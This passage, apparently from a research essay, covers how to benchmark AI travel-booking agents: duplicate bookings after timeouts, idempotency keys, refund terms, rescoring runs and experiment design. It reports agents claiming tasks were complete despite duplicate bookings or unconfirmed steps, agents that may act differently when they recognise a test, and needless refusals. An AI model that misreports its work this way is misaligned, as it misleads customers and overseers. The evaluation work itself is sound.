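Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the third case. Suppose a request times out and the service offers no protection against repeats. In one world the request never takes effect, and in another it takes effect after a delay $\delta$. Consider an agent that always completes the task in the first world within a time $T$. It can only do that by sending the request again. Until the late request becomes visible, every check gives the same result in both worlds, so the agent also sends it again in the second. The late request then takes effect as well, and there are two bookings. If $\lambda$ is the time a new booking takes to show up in a search, this happens whenever

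$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

An agent that never resends avoids the duplicate, but leaves the customer without a ticket in the first world.

The proof does not apply if the service guarantees that no request takes effect after some limit. The agent can then wait until the limit has passed, allow for the search delay, and check. Emerging Travel Group's *Check booking process*, for a hotel booking interface, tells developers to poll a booking's status until a maximum booking time, with a final check in the last second. An agent can use that maximum as its limit if the hotel's system keeps to it. Expedia's "up to 5 minutes" is a weaker limit because developers are supposed to keep checking for much longer.

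In LIMBO, waiting two minutes before checking whether a request had gone through brought exactly-once success to 99% when every late request took 90 seconds. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%. Waiting can also cause problems in travel that LIMBO does not simulate. For example, a ten-minute hold on a restaurant table would expire long before a one-hour wait ended.

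Agents that decided for themselves how long to wait did badly. All 123 that waited at least a minute before resending produced a duplicate booking. Nearly all were using services whose search results lag. They had waited for the stated lag, counting from the error, but could not know when the late request would take effect.

A check that can miss a pending request may do more harm than no check. Frontier models duplicated 28% of unprotected writes when the service's listing was up to date and 31% when it lagged, but only 13% when there was no listing. Without a listing, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened.

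Software around the agent can add to the problem. In LIMBO, a program that resent failed requests without checking, as many standard software libraries do, cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because it sent the second request before the model saw any error. A program that checked before resending made almost no difference to the frontier models, which already check. A similar program reduced duplicates in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), which tested one model on two office tasks.

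### Duplicates that nobody notices

In LIMBO's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. A customer who read such a report would have no reason to look for a second ticket.

The 24-hour free cancellation rule for US flights helps only if the customer finds the duplicate booking within 24 hours, perhaps from a second confirmation email. The share of mistakes that customers can cancel free therefore overstates how many duplicates they will cancel, because it includes those that no one will discover in time.

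LIMBO's agents also did not take more care when an action was permanent. After an ambiguous fault, they re-sent emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of episodes, compared with 6.3% for actions they could undo. The difference is too small to be sure that they were less careful with permanent actions.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label sent with a request so that the request is carried out only once, even if it is sent again. The agent might label its $280 purchase "trip-4471". If the airline receives a second request with that label, it returns the result of the first instead of issuing another ticket.

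Li's second proof shows that keys are enough to ensure exactly one ticket if the service acts on each key at most once and the agent keeps resending the request until it gets a confirmation. Every copy of the request has the same key, including copies still in transit or duplicated by the network, so the service issues at most one ticket. Because the agent doesn't stop until it gets a confirmation, the service issues at least one.

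In LIMBO's standard version, only billing and one social platform accept keys. When Li let every write that could create a duplicate accept one, the agents used keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests still in flight, the duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% among the four models tested. The two-minute wait did even better on those requests, with a duplicate rate of 1%, when every late request took 90 seconds. However, only a key sent in advance can prevent a duplicate when the network delivers a request twice.

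The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 late requests that the agent resent with the original key led to a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the second attempt, and both led to a duplicate.

A prompt's wording can affect whether an agent reuses its key after a timeout. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed models a timeout, a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two stronger models chose correctly every time. A travel agent could face a similar choice if an old booking's reference appeared in the same conversation.

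Keys prevent duplicate bookings only if the service honours them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) attached keys to every write in 12 workflows, but only three of the services honoured them, and duplicates fell only from 53% to 45% of runs. The agents in the main study ran on small, older models.

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) shows that a service that honours keys must reserve each key as soon as the first request arrives. If the service checks only for completed requests, it can accept a repeat while the first is pending, and both take effect. This happened at a parcel company, according to Sendle's *Making idempotency keys more resiliant*. The company's system now rejects a repeat that arrives too early and asks the sender to wait.

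### What carries over to travel

None of LIMBO's services sells travel, so its percentages are not estimates for flights or hotels. They also depend on Li's choices of how long late requests take and which services accept keys. The two proofs still apply to travel bookings, because they don't depend on what the agent is buying.

Some travel sellers already offer keys. Expedia Group asks developers to give each car hire booking a unique reference and to reuse it when they resend the booking. Prioticket's *Timeout Handling*, for a ticketing interface, says developers can repeat a booking request safely. But according to Expedia Group's *Common error responses*, a repeated reference can produce an error stating that an itinerary already exists. An agent that mistook this error for a failed booking and tried again with a new reference would make the duplicate booking that reusing the original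 reference had prevented.

Keys cannot prevent a second booking when seats sell out or fares change. Suppose the agent's first request took the last seat on a flight, but the reply got lost. The agent searches again, sees that the flight is sold out, and books a later one, so the customer now has tickets for two flights. The second purchase is a new request with its own key, so no airline would recognise it as a repeat. A fare rise can cause a similar problem because LIMBO's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. To pay the new fare, the agent needs a new key and loses the protection of the old one.

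Starting with a free hold makes the first step of a booking safer to retry. If the request times out and the agent sends it again, any extra hold expires on its own. The payment request still needs an idempotency key so that a retry doesn't charge the traveler twice.

Cancelling a duplicate booking can also go wrong. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a cancellation as a separate action whose outcome may be unknown. If the request to cancel the spare ticket times out an hour before the free cancellation period ends, the agent again cannot tell whether its request went through, and it has only an hour to find out and cancel for free if it didn't.

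### Agents that stop too soon

LIMBO's agents mostly erred by acting twice, but in *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which includes travel bookings, the more common mistake was to do nothing. *AGIBenchmark* tested 15 open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. Twelve of its 24 tasks require the agent to change something, and these include booking a train to a conference and reserving timed entry to attractions.

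In the ambiguous condition, the agent's first attempt at a key step returns a status such as "submitted" or "processing" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed. Each model does each task twice, once where the step has taken effect and once where it has not. The reply is the same both times, but the agent can find out whether the step took effect by listing the traveller's bookings.

| Condition | Tasks completed |
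|---|---|
| Normal reply | 70 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, and the step had taken effect | 67 of 180 |
| Ambiguous reply, and the step had not taken effect | 14 of 180 |

The ambiguous reply did little harm when the booking had gone through, but when it had not, eight of the twelve tasks had no successes. A test in which every write succeeded despite the ambiguous reply would have missed almost all of the problem.

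In the logs, the ambiguous reply appeared in 310 runs. In 235 of them, the agent neither checked the affected booking nor successfully tried again, and in most of those it submitted its work as finished. The step had not taken effect in 116 of the 235 runs, and none of those 116 succeeded. The agent tried again before checking in only 12 of the 310 runs.

The two strongest models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks with normal replies. With ambiguous replies, they completed 12 and 11 of 24, roughly what an agent would score by treating every "submitted" as a success. These models are weaker than the frontier models in LIMBO, and "submitted" sounds more reassuring than a timeout, so the results do not show that stronger agents would stop as often. Zhu and colleagues ran each case only once, and they decided to compare the two outcomes only after they had planned the study.

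Frontier models can also make the same mistake, depending on how the instructions are worded. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks such as sending exactly one invoice, and made the first attempt time out. When that attempt had not taken effect, the models completed the task in only 39 of 576 episodes. In a follow-up, Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and they completed 276 of 288. In LIMBO, by contrast, removing the request that every action happen exactly once raised duplicates from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. An instruction to "book exactly one ticket" may therefore prevent a second purchase in one system but leave the traveller without a ticket in another.

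## How to test the assumption and build benchmarks without it

A tester can estimate how much free cancellation raises an agent's score without running the agent again. Many benchmarks store the tool calls from every run, and the tester can use them to rebuild a ledger like Li's, which includes effects the agent later undid. The tester can then add the fees a real seller would have charged.

### Rescoring stored runs

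Take Mia Li's repaired run, in which the agent bought the 6 a.m. flight, cancelled it and booked the evening flights for $255. If the 6 a.m. flight cost $180, the ledger under three sets of terms is:

| Step | Free cancellation | $50 fee | Non-refundable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent books the 6 a.m. flight | $180 | $180 | $180 |
| Agent cancels it | −$180 | −$130 | $0 |
| Agent books the evening flights | $255 | $255 | $255 |
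| Customer's total | $255 | $305 | $435 |

The mistake costs her nothing, $50 or $180, although she ends with the same trip each time.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, the tester must first relax the strict database comparison, which fails runs where the agent made a mistake and then repaired it. A tester who rescored only the successful runs would find almost no repairs among them. Repaired runs fail the comparison because a cancelled booking leaves an easily recognised record in the database. *MemComposer* (2026), a study of memory for agents, prints an airline reservation with the status "cancelled" and a payment history of a $104 charge and a $104 refund.

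Let $X$ be the reservations that the agent both made and cancelled during the run. The relaxed score is

$$r_{\text{relaxed}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_T \setminus X \text{ matches } D^* \text{ apart from reservation numbers} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D_T$ is the final database and $D^*$ is the one the answer key produces. Runs that pass this test and fail the exact one are candidates for repaired runs, and their share supplies $R$ in the earlier formula for the gap. $X$ must leave out reservations that existed before the run. An agent that cancels a ticket the customer already held has caused a loss, even if the database entry looks the same.

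Stored runs can also contain actions that the agent never took. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 airline records from Princeton HAL's leaderboards and found the grading program's actions in 68% of them. The program works out the correct result by carrying out the expected bookings in the same simulated system, which adds them to the same list as the agent's actions. If an agent had bought only a wrong flight, its record could also show the right one. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list showed the complete expected sequence.

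Liu identified the extra actions by matching each action in the record to the tool calls in the model's raw output. Trimming the end of each record would miss some of them, because they sometimes sit in the middle. A tester can check the cleaned record by replaying it and comparing the result with the original score. In records with at least two expected actions, the replay reproduced the original score 70% of the time before cleaning and 92% afterwards.

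Missing grades can also distort the results. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations without starting the grading program, so only 51% of its runs received a grade and the leaderboard counted the rest as failures. Grading every run raised its accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 on the 41 tasks that use the database. The tester also needs to apply the old and new scoring rules to the same version of the tasks. When Liu regraded 800 older airline runs from τ²-Bench with newer criteria, 77 results changed, and models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points. A tester who changed the version and the fees together could mistake such a shift for an effect of the fees.

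Rescoring finds only the accounting effect, because the agent made its choices under free cancellation.

### A paired experiment

To measure the change in behaviour, the tester has to run the same tasks under different terms. Four conditions are enough:

| Condition | Terms of every new booking |
|---|---|
| Free | Full refund for 24 hours |
| Fee | Refund less $50 |
| Non-refundable | No refund |
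| Hold | No refund after payment, but a free 30-minute hold before it |

Comparing the free and non-refundable conditions shows the effect of the refund terms, and comparing the non-refundable and hold conditions shows the effect of the hold. The hold condition also tests Zhai and colleagues' view that designers can reduce the cost of compensation only by changing the tools.

Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the starting database, the customer's script and the model that plays the customer. Prices should also match, although real non-refundable fares are usually cheaper. If prices differed, the right booking might differ between conditions, and the experiment would also measure how well the agent weighs price against flexibility. The hold tool should appear in all four conditions and return "not available for this fare" in three of them, so the agent always sees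 the same list of tools.

The simulated customer's questions also need to be controlled, because the number of repairs will vary by chance if the customer asks about the departure time in some runs and not in others. The script can have the customer ask about it after every booking in half of the tasks and never in the rest, with the same split in each condition.

The agent should read the terms in the same place each time, preferably in the offer itself, as a sentence such as "This fare is non-refundable" or "Free cancellation until 3 p.m. tomorrow". The designer also has to replace τ-bench's general 24-hour rule with an instruction to follow the fare's terms, because the rule would otherwise conflict with them. A warning such as "be careful" should not appear in only one condition, because it would change behaviour on its own. Until the agent makes its first booking, the free, fee and non-refundable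 conditions differ only in the wording of the terms, so any difference in how often that booking is wrong comes from that wording.

Terms this clear make the test easier than much real shopping. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a resort whose page lists a nightly rate but no tax information, so an agent cannot tell whether a stay fits the budget. In the paper's automated survey of 330 online merchants, only 18 published enough information to determine the full price. A fifth condition could put the refund terms on a separate page to test whether the agent looks for them before it buys.

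The tester then records five things for each run:

- whether it was a clean success;
- whether it was a repaired run;
- how much money the customer lost through mistakes;
- whether the agent refused, or passed to a human, a request that the policy allowed;
- how many needless questions it asked.

A question is needless if the customer has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Asking for the "yes" that the policy requires doesn't count as needless. A program can find refusals by looking for tasks that called for a booking but ended without one. Someone has to read at least a sample of the questions, because a program can't easily tell a useful question from a repeated one.

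The comparison should be within tasks. An agent's result on the Seattle trip under free cancellation belongs beside its result on the same trip with a non-refundable fare, which removes most of the variation caused by some trips being harder than others. Combined with rescoring, the experiment splits the total change in two:

$$S_{\text{nonref}} - S_{\text{free}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{rescored}} - S_{\text{free}})}_{\text{accounting}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{nonref}} - S_{\text{rescored}})}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

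Here $S_{\text{free}}$ is the score with free cancellation, $S_{\text{rescored}}$ is the score of the same runs when the tester treats every wrong booking as non-refundable, and $S_{\text{nonref}}$ is the score of the new runs. The invented agent from earlier had 15 repaired runs, and it turns ten of them into clean runs when fares are non-refundable. Its three scores are 85%, 70% and 80%, so the accounting effect is −15 points, the behavioural effect is +10 and the total is −5.

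A simple difference in the rate of clean successes is better here than the ratio used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1. The cap suits tests of whether an agent can withstand disturbances. But if clean successes rose from 70% to 80%, the capped ratio would be 1, the same as for no change, and would hide the agent's extra care.

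### How many runs the experiment needs

Language models vary from run to run, so some pairs of runs will differ for reasons unrelated to refunds. Fixing the random seed removes only some of this variation. In the AGIBenchmark study, Zhu and colleagues accidentally repeated 11 runs with the same seeds. The three repeated on the same machine were identical word for word, but all eight repeated with a different version of the graphics driver differed. A tester can measure the background variation by running the free condition twice. The tester should also mix the order of the conditions, in case the company hosting the model changes it partway through.

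Let $p_+$ be the share of pairs in which only the non-refundable run is clean, and $p_-$ the share in which only the free run is clean. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_+ + p_-} + 0.842\sqrt{p_+ + p_- - (p_+ - p_-)^2}\right)^2}{(p_+ - p_-)^2}$$

If clean successes rise from 70% to 80%, with $p_+ = 0.2$ and $p_- = 0.1$, the formula gives 234 pairs. The corresponding test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs whose two results differ, about 70 here, to test whether they favour one condition more than chance would explain. Li used an exact version for the paired comparisons in LIMBO.

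The figure of 234 assumes a different task for every pair. Repeating a task adds less information, because an agent that misreads a date once will often misread it again. Li adjusts for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a task are. For this experiment, $m$ counts pairs, and $\rho$ applies to the difference between the two runs in each pair. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a designer with 100 tasks needs three pairs for each, and a designer with 50 tasks needs eight. If $\rho$ is 0.25, 50 tasks can never be worth more than 200 independent pairs, however often the tester repeats them.

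Adding new tasks therefore usually helps more than repeating the same ones. τ-bench's airline domain has 50 tasks, many of which call for no booking, so it is probably too small for this experiment. If tasks are repeated, the tester also can't treat every pair as independent in McNemar's test, but could instead average the differences within each task and compare those averages.

Testing the free condition against each of the other three raises the chance of a false alarm. A strict correction for three comparisons increases the requirement from 234 pairs to about 312. The tester can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

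### Changing the sandbox

A realistic sandbox needs six changes, and none of them has to make the runs less repeatable.

| Change | What happens in the sandbox | How to keep it repeatable |
|---|---|---|
| Fare terms | Every offer states its refund rule and deadline | Store the terms with the fare in the starting database |
| A clock | Time passes while the agent works | Add a fixed amount for each tool call and each reply from the customer |
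| Shrinking stock | Other customers buy seats | Write their purchases and times into the task in advance |
| Moving prices | Fares rise and fall | Make each fare depend only on the task, the flight and the simulated time |
| Partial refunds | The customer gets back the price less a fee | Calculate the refund from the stored terms and the clock |
| Expiring holds | An unpaid hold lapses | Compare its deadline with the simulated clock, and settle all holds before grading |

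The benchmark should simulate the clock, as LIMBO does. With a real clock, a slow server could make a hold lapse and the agent look careless. If each tool call takes 20 simulated seconds and each customer reply takes a minute, a run with ten calls and six replies lasts a little over nine minutes. That is long enough to test a short restaurant hold but not a 24-hour refund deadline. To reach that deadline, the customer has to leave and come back. The script might have her say that she will check with her sister, then move the clock to the next afternoon.

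Prices and seats must not depend on how often the agent searches. If the program drew a new random fare for each search, an agent that checked twice would face a different market from one that checked once. Li avoids a similar problem by deriving each episode's random seed only from the task, the action under test and the type of fault, so every model is tested under the same conditions. A travel sandbox could derive its seed from the task alone.

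The designer also needs a rule for when the agent books a seat that the script assigns to someone else. Suppose the script has another traveller buy the last morning seat at 3:12 p.m., but the agent books it at 3:10. The simplest rule is that the scripted purchase fails. But if the agent cancels at 3:15, the other traveller should get the seat, because otherwise the agent could book and cancel the last seat any number of times.

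If prices change during a test, the answer key can't require one exact payment. An agent that took five extra steps might pay $3 more for the right flight and fail. The key should instead accept any booking that meets a rule, such as any direct flight after 11 a.m. at the price in force when the customer agreed.

Refund rules are safest inside the database, as in LOGIGEN, so that no tool can refund a non-refundable ticket by accident.

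Designers who want real fares can store them. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) uses three methods for tools connected to live systems. Where past data no longer changes, it sets the clock to a chosen moment. Where data keeps changing, it saves a copy of the reply. For a write, it prepares the starting record, then reads back the result. But a call outside the prepared data reaches the live system without warning, and the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer. A travel sandbox should therefore block any search that its stored fares do not cover.

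If an agent can place holds, the benchmark designer has to decide when a run is over and how to grade a hold left open. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) checks whether benchmarks settle unfinished work before grading. It marks this check as not applicable to τ-bench, whose functions all finish immediately. The sensible default is to move the simulated clock past every deadline before grading, so that a forgotten hold counts as no booking. If the customer asked for a seat to be kept until tomorrow, however, the answer key should require an open hold.

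None of these rules affects a score unless a task triggers it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* measures a related quantity, the share of policy rules that at least three tasks test by asking for something the rule forbids. For the airline tasks of 𝜏³-Bench, that share was 31% with one language model as the judge and 46% with another. A designer can do the same count for refund terms without a judge by running a scripted agent that makes one plausible mistake in each task and recording which terms it triggers.

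### A worked example: a rail trip and a hotel

AGIBenchmark already has a task with many of these features. A traveller is going from Harbourton to Calderford for a conference that starts at 2 p.m. and ends two days later. She has a return ticket, but a timetable change has left her four minutes to change trains, and her travel rules require at least 12. The agent must book her outward train and a hotel, move her to another return train and send her the itinerary.

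There are six outward journeys, in first or second class, with non-refundable Saver fares and fully refundable Flex fares. The cheapest has a connection of only eight minutes, another cheap one arrives too late, and a tempting first-class fare breaks the travel rules. Three of the five hotels are close enough and include breakfast. The budget is 290.00, and it covers new fares, the hotel and any fare lost by cancelling a Saver ticket. Zhu and colleagues score the run with three checks:

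- The goal check requires exactly one valid ticket each way and one suitable hotel stay at the end, within budget, and an itinerary sent to the traveller. It accepts every valid combination.
- The process check fails an agent that ever booked first class, ever held two tickets for the same direction or two hotel stays at once, or cancelled the original return ticket instead of rebooking it.
- The evidence check compares the itinerary with the final bookings, and the spending the agent reported with the true figure, including any lost Saver fare.

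Under the budget rule, money lost on a mistaken booking counts towards the agent's spending. Suppose, with invented fares, that the agent buys a ticket for 60 on a train with a bad connection, cancels it, and then books a valid train for 80 and a hotel for 160. If the first ticket was a Flex fare, the 60 is refunded, the total is 240, and the run passes the goal check. If it was a Saver fare, the 60 is lost, the total is 300, and the run fails because it is over budget. The evidence check also requires an agent that loses a Saver fare but stays within budget to tell the traveller about the loss.

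The design does not distinguish runs where the agent books correctly the first time from runs where it fixes a mistake, though. An agent that buys the wrong Flex ticket, cancels it and then buys the right one can pass all three checks. It breaks the rule against two tickets only if it buys the new ticket before cancelling the old one. That order is often safer for the traveller, because the new train might sell out after the agent cancels the old ticket. A designer who adapts the task could allow a brief overlap if the old ticket is refundable, or offer a hold on the new one.

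To check the scoring, Zhu and colleagues wrote seven wrong solutions as scripts and confirmed that each failed the check it was meant to fail. One buys the cheap first-class ticket, which meets the schedule and the budget, so only the process check can reject it. A second leaves the broken return ticket unchanged, a third always takes the first option listed, and a fourth misreports the total. The rest keep outdated travel dates or handle an ambiguous reply badly. The 24 tasks have 147 such scripts in total. The designer of a travel benchmark should add at least two more, one that buys a wrong Saver ticket and replaces it, and one that does the same with a Flex ticket. If both score the same on every measure, the benchmark still treats bookings as free to undo.

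The task rarely tests whether the agent can undo a booking. In one version, the agent first reads that the conference starts a day later than it does. The correction arrives with the first search or booking call, usually before the agent has bought anything, so the agent only has to search again. Zhu and colleagues state this limit. In their software tasks, by contrast, the correction comes after the agent has first changed a file.

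A designer could use that later trigger for travel and change the conference dates just after the first ticket purchase. Flex and Saver fares would then lead to very different results. But an agent that bought the cheapest valid Saver ticket made no mistake given what it knew, so it would be unfair to fail it for exceeding a budget that the change made impossible to meet. To avoid this, the traveller's first message could say that the dates may change, which makes choosing the refundable fare part of the test.

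### Comparing scoring rules

The scoring rule determines which mistakes a benchmark can detect. The table applies four kinds of rule to Mia Li's trip, with a non-refundable 6 a.m. flight at $180. The forbidden event is booking a flight before 11 a.m. Final-state scoring has two columns because exact matching and a goal scorer give different results.

| What the agent does | Exact final state | Right booking in final state | Forbidden event | Ledger | Money lost |
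|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the evening flights | Pass | Pass | Pass | Clean success | $0 |
| Books 6 a.m., cancels, books evening | Fail | Pass | Fail | Repaired run | $180 |
| Books both and cancels neither | Fail | Pass | Fail | Ends wrong | $180 |
| Holds 6 a.m., releases it, books evening | Depends on the record left | Pass | Pass | Clean success, with a released hold | $0 |
| Passes her to a human, books nothing | Fail | Fail | Pass | Ends without a booking | $0 |

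Final-state scoring requires the fewest resources of these methods and is the easiest to audit, but it can miss changes that the agent later reversed. In an office task in the AGIBenchmark study, an agent changed an item it should have left alone and restored it in the next step. A second scoring program missed the violation because it checked only the final state for that rule. Zhu and colleagues corrected the program after comparing it with the original.

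A rule about forbidden events catches changes like this one, as long as the designer thought of the event in advance. It also favours agents that do little. One small model in the same study completed none of the 24 tasks and broke no process rules. Only three of the 276 runs that reached their goal broke a process rule, so the rules seldom changed the result. Those runs cover office, finance and software work as well as travel, so they are weak evidence of how often agents buy wrong tickets.

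A ledger keeps the most information, and the tester can derive the other scores from it. *AgentEval* (2026) argues for such records with the example of a refund agent that reports success, and notes that the same final answer can accompany different lasting effects. The drawback is that someone must decide which effects count. If a released hold counted as a wrong booking, the benchmark would penalize agents for using holds as suppliers intend.

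Money lost is the easiest result for a travel company to use. For a run that ends with the right booking, it is

$$\text{loss} = \text{charges} - \text{refunds} - q(0)$$

where $q(0)$ is the price of the right booking when the agent made its first mistake, or the price it paid if it made none. For a run without the right booking, the last term drops out, and the tester adds an estimate of what it costs the customer to have no ticket. The sum leaves out harm that has no price, and Waghmare and Sufi caution that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

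The best approach is probably to use a ledger to classify runs and report a money figure alongside the classification. Designers can do this and still compare their results with older ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses 50 airline tasks from τ²-Bench, keeps the original score unchanged and separately records whether the agent followed the policy, which doesn't count towards the total. A benchmark could report clean successes and losses next to an official score in the same way.

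### Objections

Any particular fee is arbitrary, and a designer could pick one that favours a preferred agent. The answer is to report results over a range of fees. In the earlier ranking example, agent A had 70 clean runs and 15 repaired ones, and agent B had 78 and four. If the right booking is worth $v$ and each repair costs $f$, the two are equally good, ignoring losses in runs that end wrong, when

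$$85v - 15f = 82v - 4f, \qquad f = \tfrac{3}{11}v$$

For a booking worth $110, A is better than B if a repair costs less than $30 and worse if it costs more. A company can compare that threshold with its own suppliers' terms, whatever fee the benchmark used.

Penalties for mistakes can also make inaction look good, because an agent that never books anything never loses a fare. Liu and colleagues avoid this in AGENTABSTAIN by giving credit only if the agent gets both tasks in a pair right, acting on one and holding back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random without reading the tasks can expect at most 25%. In a travel test, one customer's budget might cover the only suitable flight while the other's falls $20 short. Counting needless refusals in each condition would show whether non-refundable fares make the agent more accurate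 or just more reluctant to book.

Agents may also recognise that they are in a test. The date in τ-bench is always 15 May 2024, and its tasks have been public for more than two years. An agent that realises no money is at stake might ignore the words "non-refundable", so the experiment would understate how careful it would be with real money. Running all conditions in the same sandbox does not fix this, because recognition could weaken the effect the tester wants to measure. New tasks, current dates and plausible company names make the test harder to recognise. A tester can also search the agent's messages for remarks about being tested, and have it buy a few dozen cheap tickets with real money to see whether it checks details as often as it did in the sandbox. Finding that refund terms make no difference in simulation is weak evidence that they would make none in practice.

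Rescoring costs little because it needs no new agent runs. Liu found all the errors described above from published files, without calling a model. The paired experiment is more expensive. With 100 tasks, four conditions and three runs of each, it needs 1,200 runs per agent, which would cost $732 at the 2024 price of 61 cents per τ-bench conversation. The 1,080 runs in AGIBenchmark took about 134 machine-hours on models the researchers ran themselves. Writing 100 sound tasks with refund terms and correct answer keys would probably cost far more than running them, given how many faults testers have found in the original 50.

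### What to report

A benchmark for booking agents should publish the following with its scores:

- the refund terms of every type of booking, and where the agent reads them;
- the shares of clean successes, repaired runs, runs that end wrong and needless refusals;
- the average and the largest loss per run, over a range of fees;
- the number of tasks in which a plausible mistake would cost money;
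- how time passes, how prices and stock change, and what happens to holds that are open at the end;
- which model plays the customer, and whether the script makes the customer check the booking;
- the share of runs that the grading program actually graded;
- who carried out each recorded action: the agent, the simulated customer or the grading program;
- the versions of the tasks and the grading program, with a list of changed results after any regrading.
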